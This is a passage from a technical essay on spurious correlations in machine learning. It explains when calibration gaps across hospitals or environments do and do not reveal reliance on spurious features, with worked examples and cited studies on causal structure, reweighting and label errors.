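The proof holds whether the features are core or spurious. It applies both to a model that receives the group as an input and to one that can work out the group from X. Ordinary training also favors such scores, because recognizing the hospital can lower the loss.

Real medical images often reveal their source, as Zech and colleagues found for chest X-rays. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports a similar problem in large networks trained on images of tissue. In every network tested, the similarity between two images' representations depended strongly on whether the images came from the same medical center. An image's 50 nearest neighbors shared its cancer type more often than its center in only one of the networks.

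The color classifier in this example gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in one environment and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other. No score occurs in both, so there is nothing to compare. Reporting the fraction of cases in the shared score range, as in the measurement procedure above, would show this.

But a model can rely on a spurious feature and show no gap even when the groups' scores overlap. Suppose the spurious feature is image brightness, and the log-odds of illness are twice the brightness in one hospital and equal to it in the other. A model that can identify the hospital can apply the right multiplier in each. If brightness varies widely, both hospitals will have scores across the whole range, and patients with the same score will have the same rate of illness in both.

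A probe for the environment is a small classifier trained to predict the hospital from the model's representation. If a good probe fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its scores by hospital. Success is harder to interpret, because the representation may contain information about the hospital that the model doesn't use.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with age instead of hospital in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on two versions of a dataset. Patients with and without fluid had similar ages in the balanced version, but their ages differed by 11 years on average in the biased version. A probe could predict age equally well from some networks trained on each version, to within about 9 years. Yet performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for the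 networks trained on balanced data and by 47% for those trained on biased data.

They therefore recommend changing how much age information a network contains and measuring the effect. They trained 125 networks with an extra output for age, which encouraged some networks to keep age information and others to discard it. On the biased data, networks with more age information were less fair, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between the probe's error and unfairness. On the balanced data, they found no significant relationship. Their measure of unfairness was based on separation, not sufficiency. To test for reliance on the hospital, a developer could vary the hospital information in the same way and measure accuracy at a new hospital.

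The model in the example has learned how reliable color is in two environments, but its training data doesn't show how reliable color is elsewhere. If color agrees with the label 70% of the time in a third environment, the model might still score red images 0.8, as it does in the environment where color is 80% reliable. Only 70% of them would be positive, so a gap of 0.10 would appear. A developer with data from several hospitals can check for such a gap by leaving one hospital out of training and testing the model on it.

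But one hospital may not be enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a nonlinear predictor that is nearly identical to the best stable predictor on the training data, and whose reliance on spurious features appears only in environments far enough from these data. No measurement in the training environments could reliably distinguish it from a sound model. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them.

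### Scores that carry little information

A model can rely entirely on a spurious feature and have no gap if it gives everyone their group's base rate as a score. For example, a model that uses only the hospital's token could score every patient from Mount Sinai 0.342 and every patient from the NIH 0.012, which are the pneumonia rates in Zech and colleagues' data. It would have no gap because it would be calibrated in both hospitals.

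Wald and colleagues say that calibration across environments therefore also needs some guarantee of accuracy. Pooling the patients to measure accuracy would be misleading here, since ranking them by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC has to be calculated within each hospital, where this model scores 0.5, no better than guessing. Each hospital needs its own AUC because a model could detect pneumonia well in one and assign the base rate to everyone in the other.

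Accuracy within each environment shows whether the score is informative, but not where the information comes from. The color classifier on Colored MNIST would pass this test because it is 80% accurate in one training environment and 90% accurate in the other.

### Recalibration by group

If a finished model has a gap, its developer can remove the gap without retraining by correcting the scores separately in each group. Suppose a color classifier scores red images 0.85 and green images 0.15 in both environments, with a pairwise gap of 0.10. Replacing each score with the outcome rate for that color in its own environment gives 0.9 and 0.1 in one environment and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other, the same scores as the model that recognized the environment. This removes the gap but doesn't change the model's decision on any image, so the model is still only 10% accurate at test.

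The proof above covers this too, with the old score as Φ(X). Anyone who knows the group when making a prediction can therefore reduce any model's gap to zero.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) provides an experimental parallel. It tested prediction sets from classifiers on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. With one threshold for all groups, those from an ordinarily trained bird classifier did so 89% of the time overall but only 51% of the time for waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group raised coverage in the worst group to 85% without changing the model or its scores.

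The separate thresholds also hid most of the differences between training methods. Coverage in the worst group varied by up to 36 percentage points between methods with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. The figures from separate thresholds alone would barely distinguish a model trained to resist misleading backgrounds from an ordinary one.

When Octadion and colleagues retrained a whole network on Waterbirds in three ways, coverage with separate thresholds differed by only 0.4 points, but worst-group accuracy ranged from 47% to 74%. A probe could still recover the spurious feature (the background in Waterbirds, the person's recorded sex in CelebA) from the features of every network tested, with an AUC of at least 0.945.

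This study measured coverage rather than the calibration of probabilities, and its groups were combinations of label and spurious feature rather than environments. But in both cases, correcting by group repairs the reported numbers without changing the features the model uses. An auditor should ask for the uncorrected scores and measure the gap on those. Testing the model on data from a new hospital is another good test, since no correction exists for that hospital yet.

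### Labels with different errors in each group

All the calculations so far assume that the labels are right. But recorded diagnoses contain errors, and the error rates can differ between groups. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that doctors miss heart disease more often in women than in men.

Let m be the share of ill patients whom a hospital records as healthy, and u the share of healthy patients whom it records as ill. Then

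recorded rate = true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × u

Suppose a model gives every patient with a certain token a score of 0.6, and in each of two hospitals, 60% of these patients have a recorded diagnosis. The first hospital makes no errors. The second misses a quarter of its ill patients but makes no other errors, so the true illness rate among its patients with the token is 0.6 / 0.75 = 80%. This rate differs by 20 percentage points between the hospitals, but the gap on the recorded labels is zero.

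Zhang and colleagues analyze the case where errors in the recorded labels depend only on the true label and the group. If the error rates are the same in every group, a score that is sufficient on the recorded labels is also sufficient on the true labels. If the rates differ, such a score generally has a gap on the true labels.

Exceptions occur only by coincidence. For example, one hospital might miss 20% of ill patients, while another misses 30% and also records 10% of healthy patients as ill. If half of the patients at each hospital are ill, both hospitals record 40% as ill. If 80% are ill, they record 64% and 58%. For a yes-or-no label, each hospital's recorded rate is a linear function of the true rate. Two different lines cross at most once, so the recorded rates can match at only one true rate.

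Zhang and colleagues added errors to the training labels of one group and measured the gap on clean test labels. On census data used to predict income, ordinary training gave a gap of 0.040 with the faulty labels and 0.003 with clean ones. On data about which law students pass the bar exam, the gaps were 0.108 and 0.018.

Their method can correct for the errors during training, but it needs each group's error rates, which are impossible to estimate from the recorded labels without further assumptions. Experts could check the labels more directly by relabeling a random sample from each hospital. To detect the difference between 60% and 80% four times out of five, with a standard test at the 5% level, they would need to relabel about 80 patients with that score from each hospital.

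Label errors can also depend on the spurious feature itself. If radiologists everywhere are more inclined to record pneumonia when an X-ray has the portable-machine marker, the marker will predict the recorded diagnosis equally well in every hospital. A model that relies on the marker will have no gap, and testing it at a new hospital where radiologists have the same habit won't reveal the problem. Having experts relabel the X-rays can reveal it if they don't see the marker.

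### Editing the suspect feature

If a developer suspects that a model relies on a particular feature, the simplest check is to change that feature and see whether the score changes. Recoloring a red digit green lowers the color classifier's score from 0.85 to 0.15, even if color was equally reliable in both training environments. This test doesn't require labels or a second environment.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* includes an experiment of this kind on film reviews. In training, the name Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. At test, the researchers compared each review in its original form with versions that contained the name matching its label or the opposite name:

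| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| With the matching name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| With the opposite name | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Pooled test set | 73.9% | 70.4% |

The ordinarily trained model has higher pooled accuracy, although the edits show that it relied far more on the names. Accuracy can also understate reliance, because a name may push predictions toward the right label for some reviews and toward the wrong one for others, and these effects can cancel out. Counting how many individual scores change avoids this problem.

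Editing a feature can show that a model uses it, but not that it is spurious. A good pneumonia model should also change its prediction if someone edits the shadow on the lung. Some features, such as the hospital an X-ray came from, are hard to edit. Painting over a token is easy, but it leaves many other clues, because most regions of an X-ray are each enough to identify the hospital.

Automated detectors can search for features that nobody has thought to edit, but individual detectors are unreliable. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detectors that look for traces of attributes such as sex, age and race in a network's representation. Three of them reported a shortcut in every simulated dataset that had none. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 detectors used in the simulations to agree eliminated these false alarms.

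On two collections of real chest X-rays, 5 to 8 of the 13 detectors flagged sex, depending on the collection and the network. When Cajas and colleagues excluded the three detectors that always raise an alarm, only 2 to 5 of the remaining 10 flagged it. Most of these detectors measure whether the representation contains an attribute, so they have the same limitation as a probe. They are better suited to choosing which features to edit than to deciding whether the model relies on those features.

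## When a model ignores spurious features and still shows a gap

A model that uses only core features can still have a large sufficiency gap. The simplest cause is a difference in base rates between environments.

### Unequal base rates

Suppose someone builds a dataset like Colored MNIST in the opposite order, choosing the label first and then a digit whose shape matches the label 75% of the time. The dataset has two environments of 1,000 images each, with 50% positive labels in the first and 20% in the second. A classifier that uses only shape predicts positive for digits 5 to 9, so in both environments it is right for 75% of positives and of negatives.

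| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Images called positive | 500, of which 375 positive (75%) | 350, of which 150 positive (43%) |
| Images called negative | 500, of which 125 positive (25%) | 650, of which 50 positive (8%) |

The outcome rates differ by 0.32 among the images called positive and by 0.17 among the rest. The pairwise gap is about 0.24, more than twice the color classifier's gap of 0.10 on Colored MNIST.

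Bayes' rule explains the difference. The odds that an image with a given shape is positive equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the shape's frequency among positives divided by its frequency among negatives. For high digits, this ratio is 75% / 25% = 3 in both environments. The base-rate odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the final odds are 3 to 1 and 3 to 4. Real base rates can differ much more. Zech and colleagues found pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. At those rates, 61% of the patients an equally accurate classifier called ill at Mount Sinai would have pneumonia, compared with 3.5% at the NIH.

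Separation holds exactly in this example, because the classifier classifies 75% of positives and 25% of negatives as positive in both environments. The share of high digits among positives stays the same across environments while the share of positives among high digits changes, so whether shape's link to the label is stable depends on which share is measured. By Wald and colleagues' definition, even this classifier contains a spurious correlation, since the label still depends on the environment once the score is known.

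The gap reflects a real problem, since a score of 0.75 for high digits would be far too high in the second environment. But it is a poor guide to which features the model should drop. A model that ignored the image and gave every image the same score would have an even larger gap of 0.30, the difference between the base rates. A model that could recognize the environment, say from a hospital's metal token, could score the four sets of images 0.75, 0.25, 0.43 and 0.08. It would have no gap and be more accurate (77.5% against 75%), so penalizing the gap would encourage the model to use the token.

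*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes the same conflict for invariant risk minimization. In sentiment classification, the writer's opinion produces the words. If the share of favorable reviews varies between environments, then by Bayes' rule the best predictor also varies, but the method is designed to find one that is best in all of them. Wald and colleagues avoid this problem in their first theorem by assuming equal base rates, and Chen and colleagues' label balance condition rules it out for inferred groups.

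### When the feature causes the label

Unequal base rates don't always produce a gap. Suppose a risk factor causes a disease, and in each of two towns, 75% of people with the factor and 25% of people without it fall ill. If 50% of people in the first town and 80% in the second have the factor, the base rates are 50% and 65%. A model that uses only this factor gives scores of 0.75 and 0.25, which are correct in both towns.

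| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, among people with the factor | 75% | 75% |
| Ill, among people without it | 25% | 25% |
| Have the factor, among the ill | 75% | 92% |
| Have the factor, among the healthy | 25% | 57% |

Sufficiency holds here, but separation fails. An analyst who tested separation would find that healthy people in the second town score higher on average than healthy people in the first (0.54 versus 0.375), and might wrongly conclude that the model is unreliable.

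How researchers collect data can matter as much as the direction of cause and effect. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are ill, and a researcher keeps the records of every ill patient but only a quarter of the healthy ones. Half the patients in that dataset are ill. If another researcher keeps all of the same hospital's records, the two datasets have base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the digit example, and the same classifier has a gap of 0.24 between them.

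### Which condition should hold

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, work out which condition the core features satisfy under different causal structures. They assume that an unobserved common cause links the label to the spurious features, and that only the distribution of this common cause changes between environments. They prove that just three families of causal structure fit these assumptions:

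| Structure | Example | What stays the same | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Detecting eye disease from a photo of the retina | How the disease looks | Separation |
| The core features cause the label | Predicting disease from medical tests that reflect both its causes and its effects | The outcome rate for given core features | Sufficiency |
| The features cause the label, but the common cause also affects it | Predicting from a review's text whether readers find it helpful | How common each core feature is | Independence |

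Independence means that scores have the same distribution in every environment. In the review example, readers of book reviews may be more upbeat than readers of electronics reviews, and more likely to vote any review helpful. The same text then has a different chance of a helpful vote in each environment, so sufficiency fails even for a model that uses only the quality of the writing.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, had earlier derived similar conditions for a known spurious feature, such as a film's genre, instead of an environment. They call a model counterfactually invariant if changing the spurious feature alone would never change the score. Nobody can observe both versions of a real case, so they derive consequences of invariance that can be checked in ordinary data. If the label causes the features, an invariant model's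 score must be unrelated to the spurious feature among cases with the same label. If the features cause the label and a common cause links the label to the spurious feature, the score must be unrelated to the spurious feature overall. If the link instead comes from how cases were selected, the score must again be unrelated to the spurious feature among cases with the same label, provided that the spurious feature adds no information of its own.

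A model can meet the right condition without being counterfactually invariant, because the condition concerns distributions rather than individual cases. Veitch and colleagues therefore tested whether penalizing violations makes individual predictions more stable. In one experiment, they attached a meaningless marker, correlated with the star rating, to "the" and "a" in clothing reviews, then predicted the rating from the text. When they penalized violations of the condition that matches this structure, switching the marker changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the independence condition was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty reduced accuracy.

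Using the wrong condition can do harm. When BERT was trained to predict from a review whether the product was tagged as clothing, the independence penalty made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. For predicting helpfulness votes, where the text comes before the votes, independence was the condition that improved accuracy under shift. These experiments used only BERT and a few text tasks, but the mismatched penalties failed as the theory predicts.

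### A guarantee for separation

In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) give a performance reason to prefer separation when the label causes the features. In their example, a model that predicts pneumonia might use the patient's sex as a shortcut. They prove that if the model satisfies separation between the sexes, its average loss stays the same however the link between sex and pneumonia changes.

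The proof divides patients into four groups by sex and diagnosis. How X-rays look within each group doesn't change, so the model's average loss in each group doesn't change either. Under separation, women and men with the same diagnosis have the same average loss, so changing the share of women among the ill or the healthy can't change the overall average loss.

Both this guarantee and the corresponding one from Veitch and colleagues require the overall base rate to stay constant. Makar and D'Amour also assume that every combination of sex and diagnosis occurs in training, and that the model can fully recover the signs of illness from the image. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) gives a minimal case in which recovery is impossible because the input shows only whether at least one of two things is present. For example, if an image is dark exactly when the patient is ill, the machine is portable,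 or both, then every dark image of a healthy patient comes from a portable machine. Any model that uses darkness therefore violates separation between machine types.

Makar and D'Amour tested the theory on 21,232 chest X-ray studies, which they sampled so that women made up 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of healthy ones. An ordinary network relied on patients' sex. It did best on test data with the same proportions, and its performance fell quickly as the proportions changed. Across the methods they compared, smaller violations of separation were associated with more stable losses.

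This sample shows how misleading sufficiency could be as a test of reliance on sex. Overall, 30% of patients had pneumonia, so the base rates were 79% for women and 4.5% for men. If a model ignored sex and correctly classified 75% of ill patients and 75% of healthy ones, about 92% of the women it classified as ill would actually be ill, compared with 12.5% of the men. However, the experiment used selective sampling to create the shift that the theorem covers, and kept the base rate fixed at test. It supports the theorem under the theorem's own assumptions, but provides little evidence about hospitals where the base rate also changes.

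### Why no single condition is enough

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is correct for every kind of shift. They distinguish four relationships between a spurious feature and the label: the two are unrelated, the label influences the feature, they share a common cause, or the way cases were selected links them. If they share a common cause, the core features must be independent of the spurious feature overall. If the label influences the feature, or selection links them, the core features must be independent of the spurious feature among cases with the same label. A training method such as invariant risk minimization, which is built on one fixed condition, will therefore fail on some dataset.

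If the core features are also more common in some environments than in others, these conditions hold only within each environment. An experiment with photographs of toys shows how much this matters. The type of toy influenced the lighting, and each environment contained different toys:

| Condition imposed during training | Accuracy in a new environment |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
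| Independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| Independent of lighting within each environment | 76.2% |
| Independent of lighting among toys of the same type | 79.7% |
| Independent of lighting among toys of the same type within each environment | 85.4% |

The last condition is the correct one. Even the worst of the others beat ordinary training by 7 points, so part of the gain probably comes from knowing how each photograph was lit. Kaur and colleagues also chose the settings on validation data that resembled the test environment. Still, all four conditions had the same advantages, so the 13-point difference between the best and worst is good evidence that the choice of condition matters.

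Their method requires the developer to specify the relationship between each spurious feature and the label. They show that this relationship can be inferred from the data in special cases, such as when the core features are equally common in every environment and all the spurious features are recorded, but not in general.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tries to do without this knowledge. It observes that a model can satisfy the correct condition and stay accurate, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one. This works for the risk factor example, where a model could achieve separation only by ignoring the factor. It would fail in the digit example if the images revealed their environment. Sufficiency is the wrong condition there, but a model could then satisfy it and gain accuracy by recognizing the environment.

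### Correcting for base rates

When the label causes the features, an analyst can remove the effect of unequal base rates by reweighting the cases before measuring the gap. In the digit example, each positive image in the second environment gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each negative image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The 150 positives and 200 negatives among the high digits then count as 375 and 125, the same as in the first environment.

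Suppose the images are also colored, and color agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second:

| Classifier | Pairwise gap as measured | Pairwise gap after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.24 | 0 |
| Color only | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Before reweighting, the classifier that relies on the spurious feature has the smaller gap. Afterwards only that classifier has one.

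The correction is harmful if the feature causes the label. Reweighting the second town to a base rate of 50% would lower the apparent illness rate among people with the risk factor from 75% to 62%, and would create a gap of about 0.12 for a model that had none.

Testing sufficiency after reweighting is less strict than testing separation. In the earlier example of two hospitals, sufficiency holds, but separation fails because ill patients have an average score of 0.5 at the hospital with blurred images and 1 at the hospital with clear ones. An analyst who wants to ignore differences in image quality should therefore reweight and test sufficiency.

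Reweighting can also be part of training. Makar and D'Amour weight each patient by

(share with this diagnosis × share of this sex) / share with this diagnosis and sex

Weighting the patients gives women and men the same base rate of pneumonia. Each ill woman counts 0.38 times, each healthy woman 3.4 times, each healthy man 0.73 times and each ill man 6.6 times. Training then penalizes differences between the representations of women and men in the weighted data. This worked better than penalizing the differences separately for ill and healthy patients, which left few patients in each comparison. But ill men have a large influence on the result despite being only 3% of the sample, and more skewed base rates would make the weights more extreme. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) applies the same idea of separation to environments, training a representation to be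 independent of the environment among cases with the same label.

A model that satisfies separation still needs different probabilities where the base rate differs. If the new base rate is known, the developer can multiply the odds from each score by the new base-rate odds and divide by the old ones. For high digits, this turns odds of 3 to 1 into 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. The correction changes only one number per hospital, so it can't hide a spurious feature as easily as full recalibration by group can. On the original Colored MNIST, where the base rates are equal, it would leave the color classifier's gap of 0.10 unchanged.

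Usually nobody knows the new base rate in advance. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) shows that a model satisfying the label-conditional condition can fail when the base rate changes, and proposes training with weights that minimize the worst-case loss when the new rate is unknown. In *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, Jiang and Veitch (2022) instead add together a fixed part, meant to use only stable features, and a part that can be adjusted with a few labeled cases from the new environment. The adjustment uses unstable features by design, which helps in that environment but would create a gap if the developer reused the adjusted model elsewhere.

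### Real differences and missing variables

Groups can also differ in ways that no reweighting by label will remove. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Pfohl and colleagues, lists four simple ways in which groups may differ, and asks which criteria the best possible predictor would satisfy if it didn't know the group:

| What differs between groups | Sufficiency | Separation |
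|---|---|---|
| How common the features are, when features cause the label | Holds | Fails |
| The risk for given features, when features cause the label | Fails | Fails |
| The base rate, when the label causes the features | Fails | Holds |
| How the label shows in the features, when the label causes them | Fails | Fails |

"Fails" here means that the causal structure doesn't guarantee the criterion, though it may hold by coincidence. So in three of the four situations, we should expect a gap even from a model trained without errors on unlimited data.

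Makar and D'Amour give an example of the last situation. Heart conditions look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults. A model that treats the same tracing the same way for both groups will have a gap between them, even though a doctor would want it to use the heart's electrical signal. Giving the model the patient's age is a better remedy than removing the signal.

A model that ignores spurious features can still show a gap if its input lacks a relevant variable. Suppose a model predicts infection from age alone, and patients of a certain age have a 10% risk if vaccinated and a 50% risk if not. If 75% of these patients are vaccinated in one hospital and 25% in another, their average risk is 20% in the first and 40% in the second. The model gives them all the same score, so the gap at that score is 0.20. Adding vaccination status to the input would remove the gap,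 while removing age would only make the predictions worse.

Such a gap is ambiguous because the link between age and illness is unstable when vaccination status is missing. Wald and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming there are no hidden variables, but that assumption is hard to defend in a hospital. The gap is a valid warning that the model's probabilities may be wrong elsewhere, but a model that relied on a metal token would show the same gap.

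### Underfitted models

A model can also create a gap by using stable features too crudely. Suppose that in every hospital, 90% of patients with a large shadow on the lung are ill, and 60% of patients with a small one are. An underfitted model uses only whether there is a shadow and gives all these patients a score of 0.75. That score is correct in a hospital where the two sizes are equally common. In a hospital where 80% of the shadows are small, only 66% of these patients are ill, so the model has a gap of 0.09. A model that scored large shadows 0.9 and small ones 0.6 would have no gap.

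This is one reason the gap rose when Liu and colleagues removed features from their models or restricted the weights. Poor calibration alone does not raise the gap if it is the same in every hospital.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to narrow down the cause of a difference in performance between groups. The analyst reweights the whole population to match one group's distribution of features, labels or scores, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. For a model that doesn't receive the group as an input, matching the features should remove the difference if only the distribution of features varies between groups. Matching the labels should remove it if the label causes the features and only the base rate varies. Matching the scores gives a test of sufficiency. Their simulations mostly agreed with these predictions.

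The comparison can mislead if the model is poor. When groups differ only in how often the features occur, matching the groups on those features removes the gap for any model without access to the group, however badly it fits. The comparison is also of little use when the features almost identify the group, as chest X-rays do with hospitals, because the group then appears to add no information, whatever the true cause of the gap.

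Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on American census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. When the task was to predict who has public health insurance, a model that wasn't given the group violated sufficiency for nearly all groups, and adding the group improved predictions for nearly all of them. Matching the groups on the recorded features generally didn't explain the differences in performance, so the groups must differ in something other than how often those features occur. When the task was to predict income, the model violated sufficiency only for the group labeled "Other". Adding race and ethnicity to the input did not remove the violation, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group badly because the data included relatively few of its members. The causal structure behind the census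 data is unknown, so we can't tell from the insurance result whether the missing information is a variable that someone could record, such as a person's state of health, or a difference in base rates.
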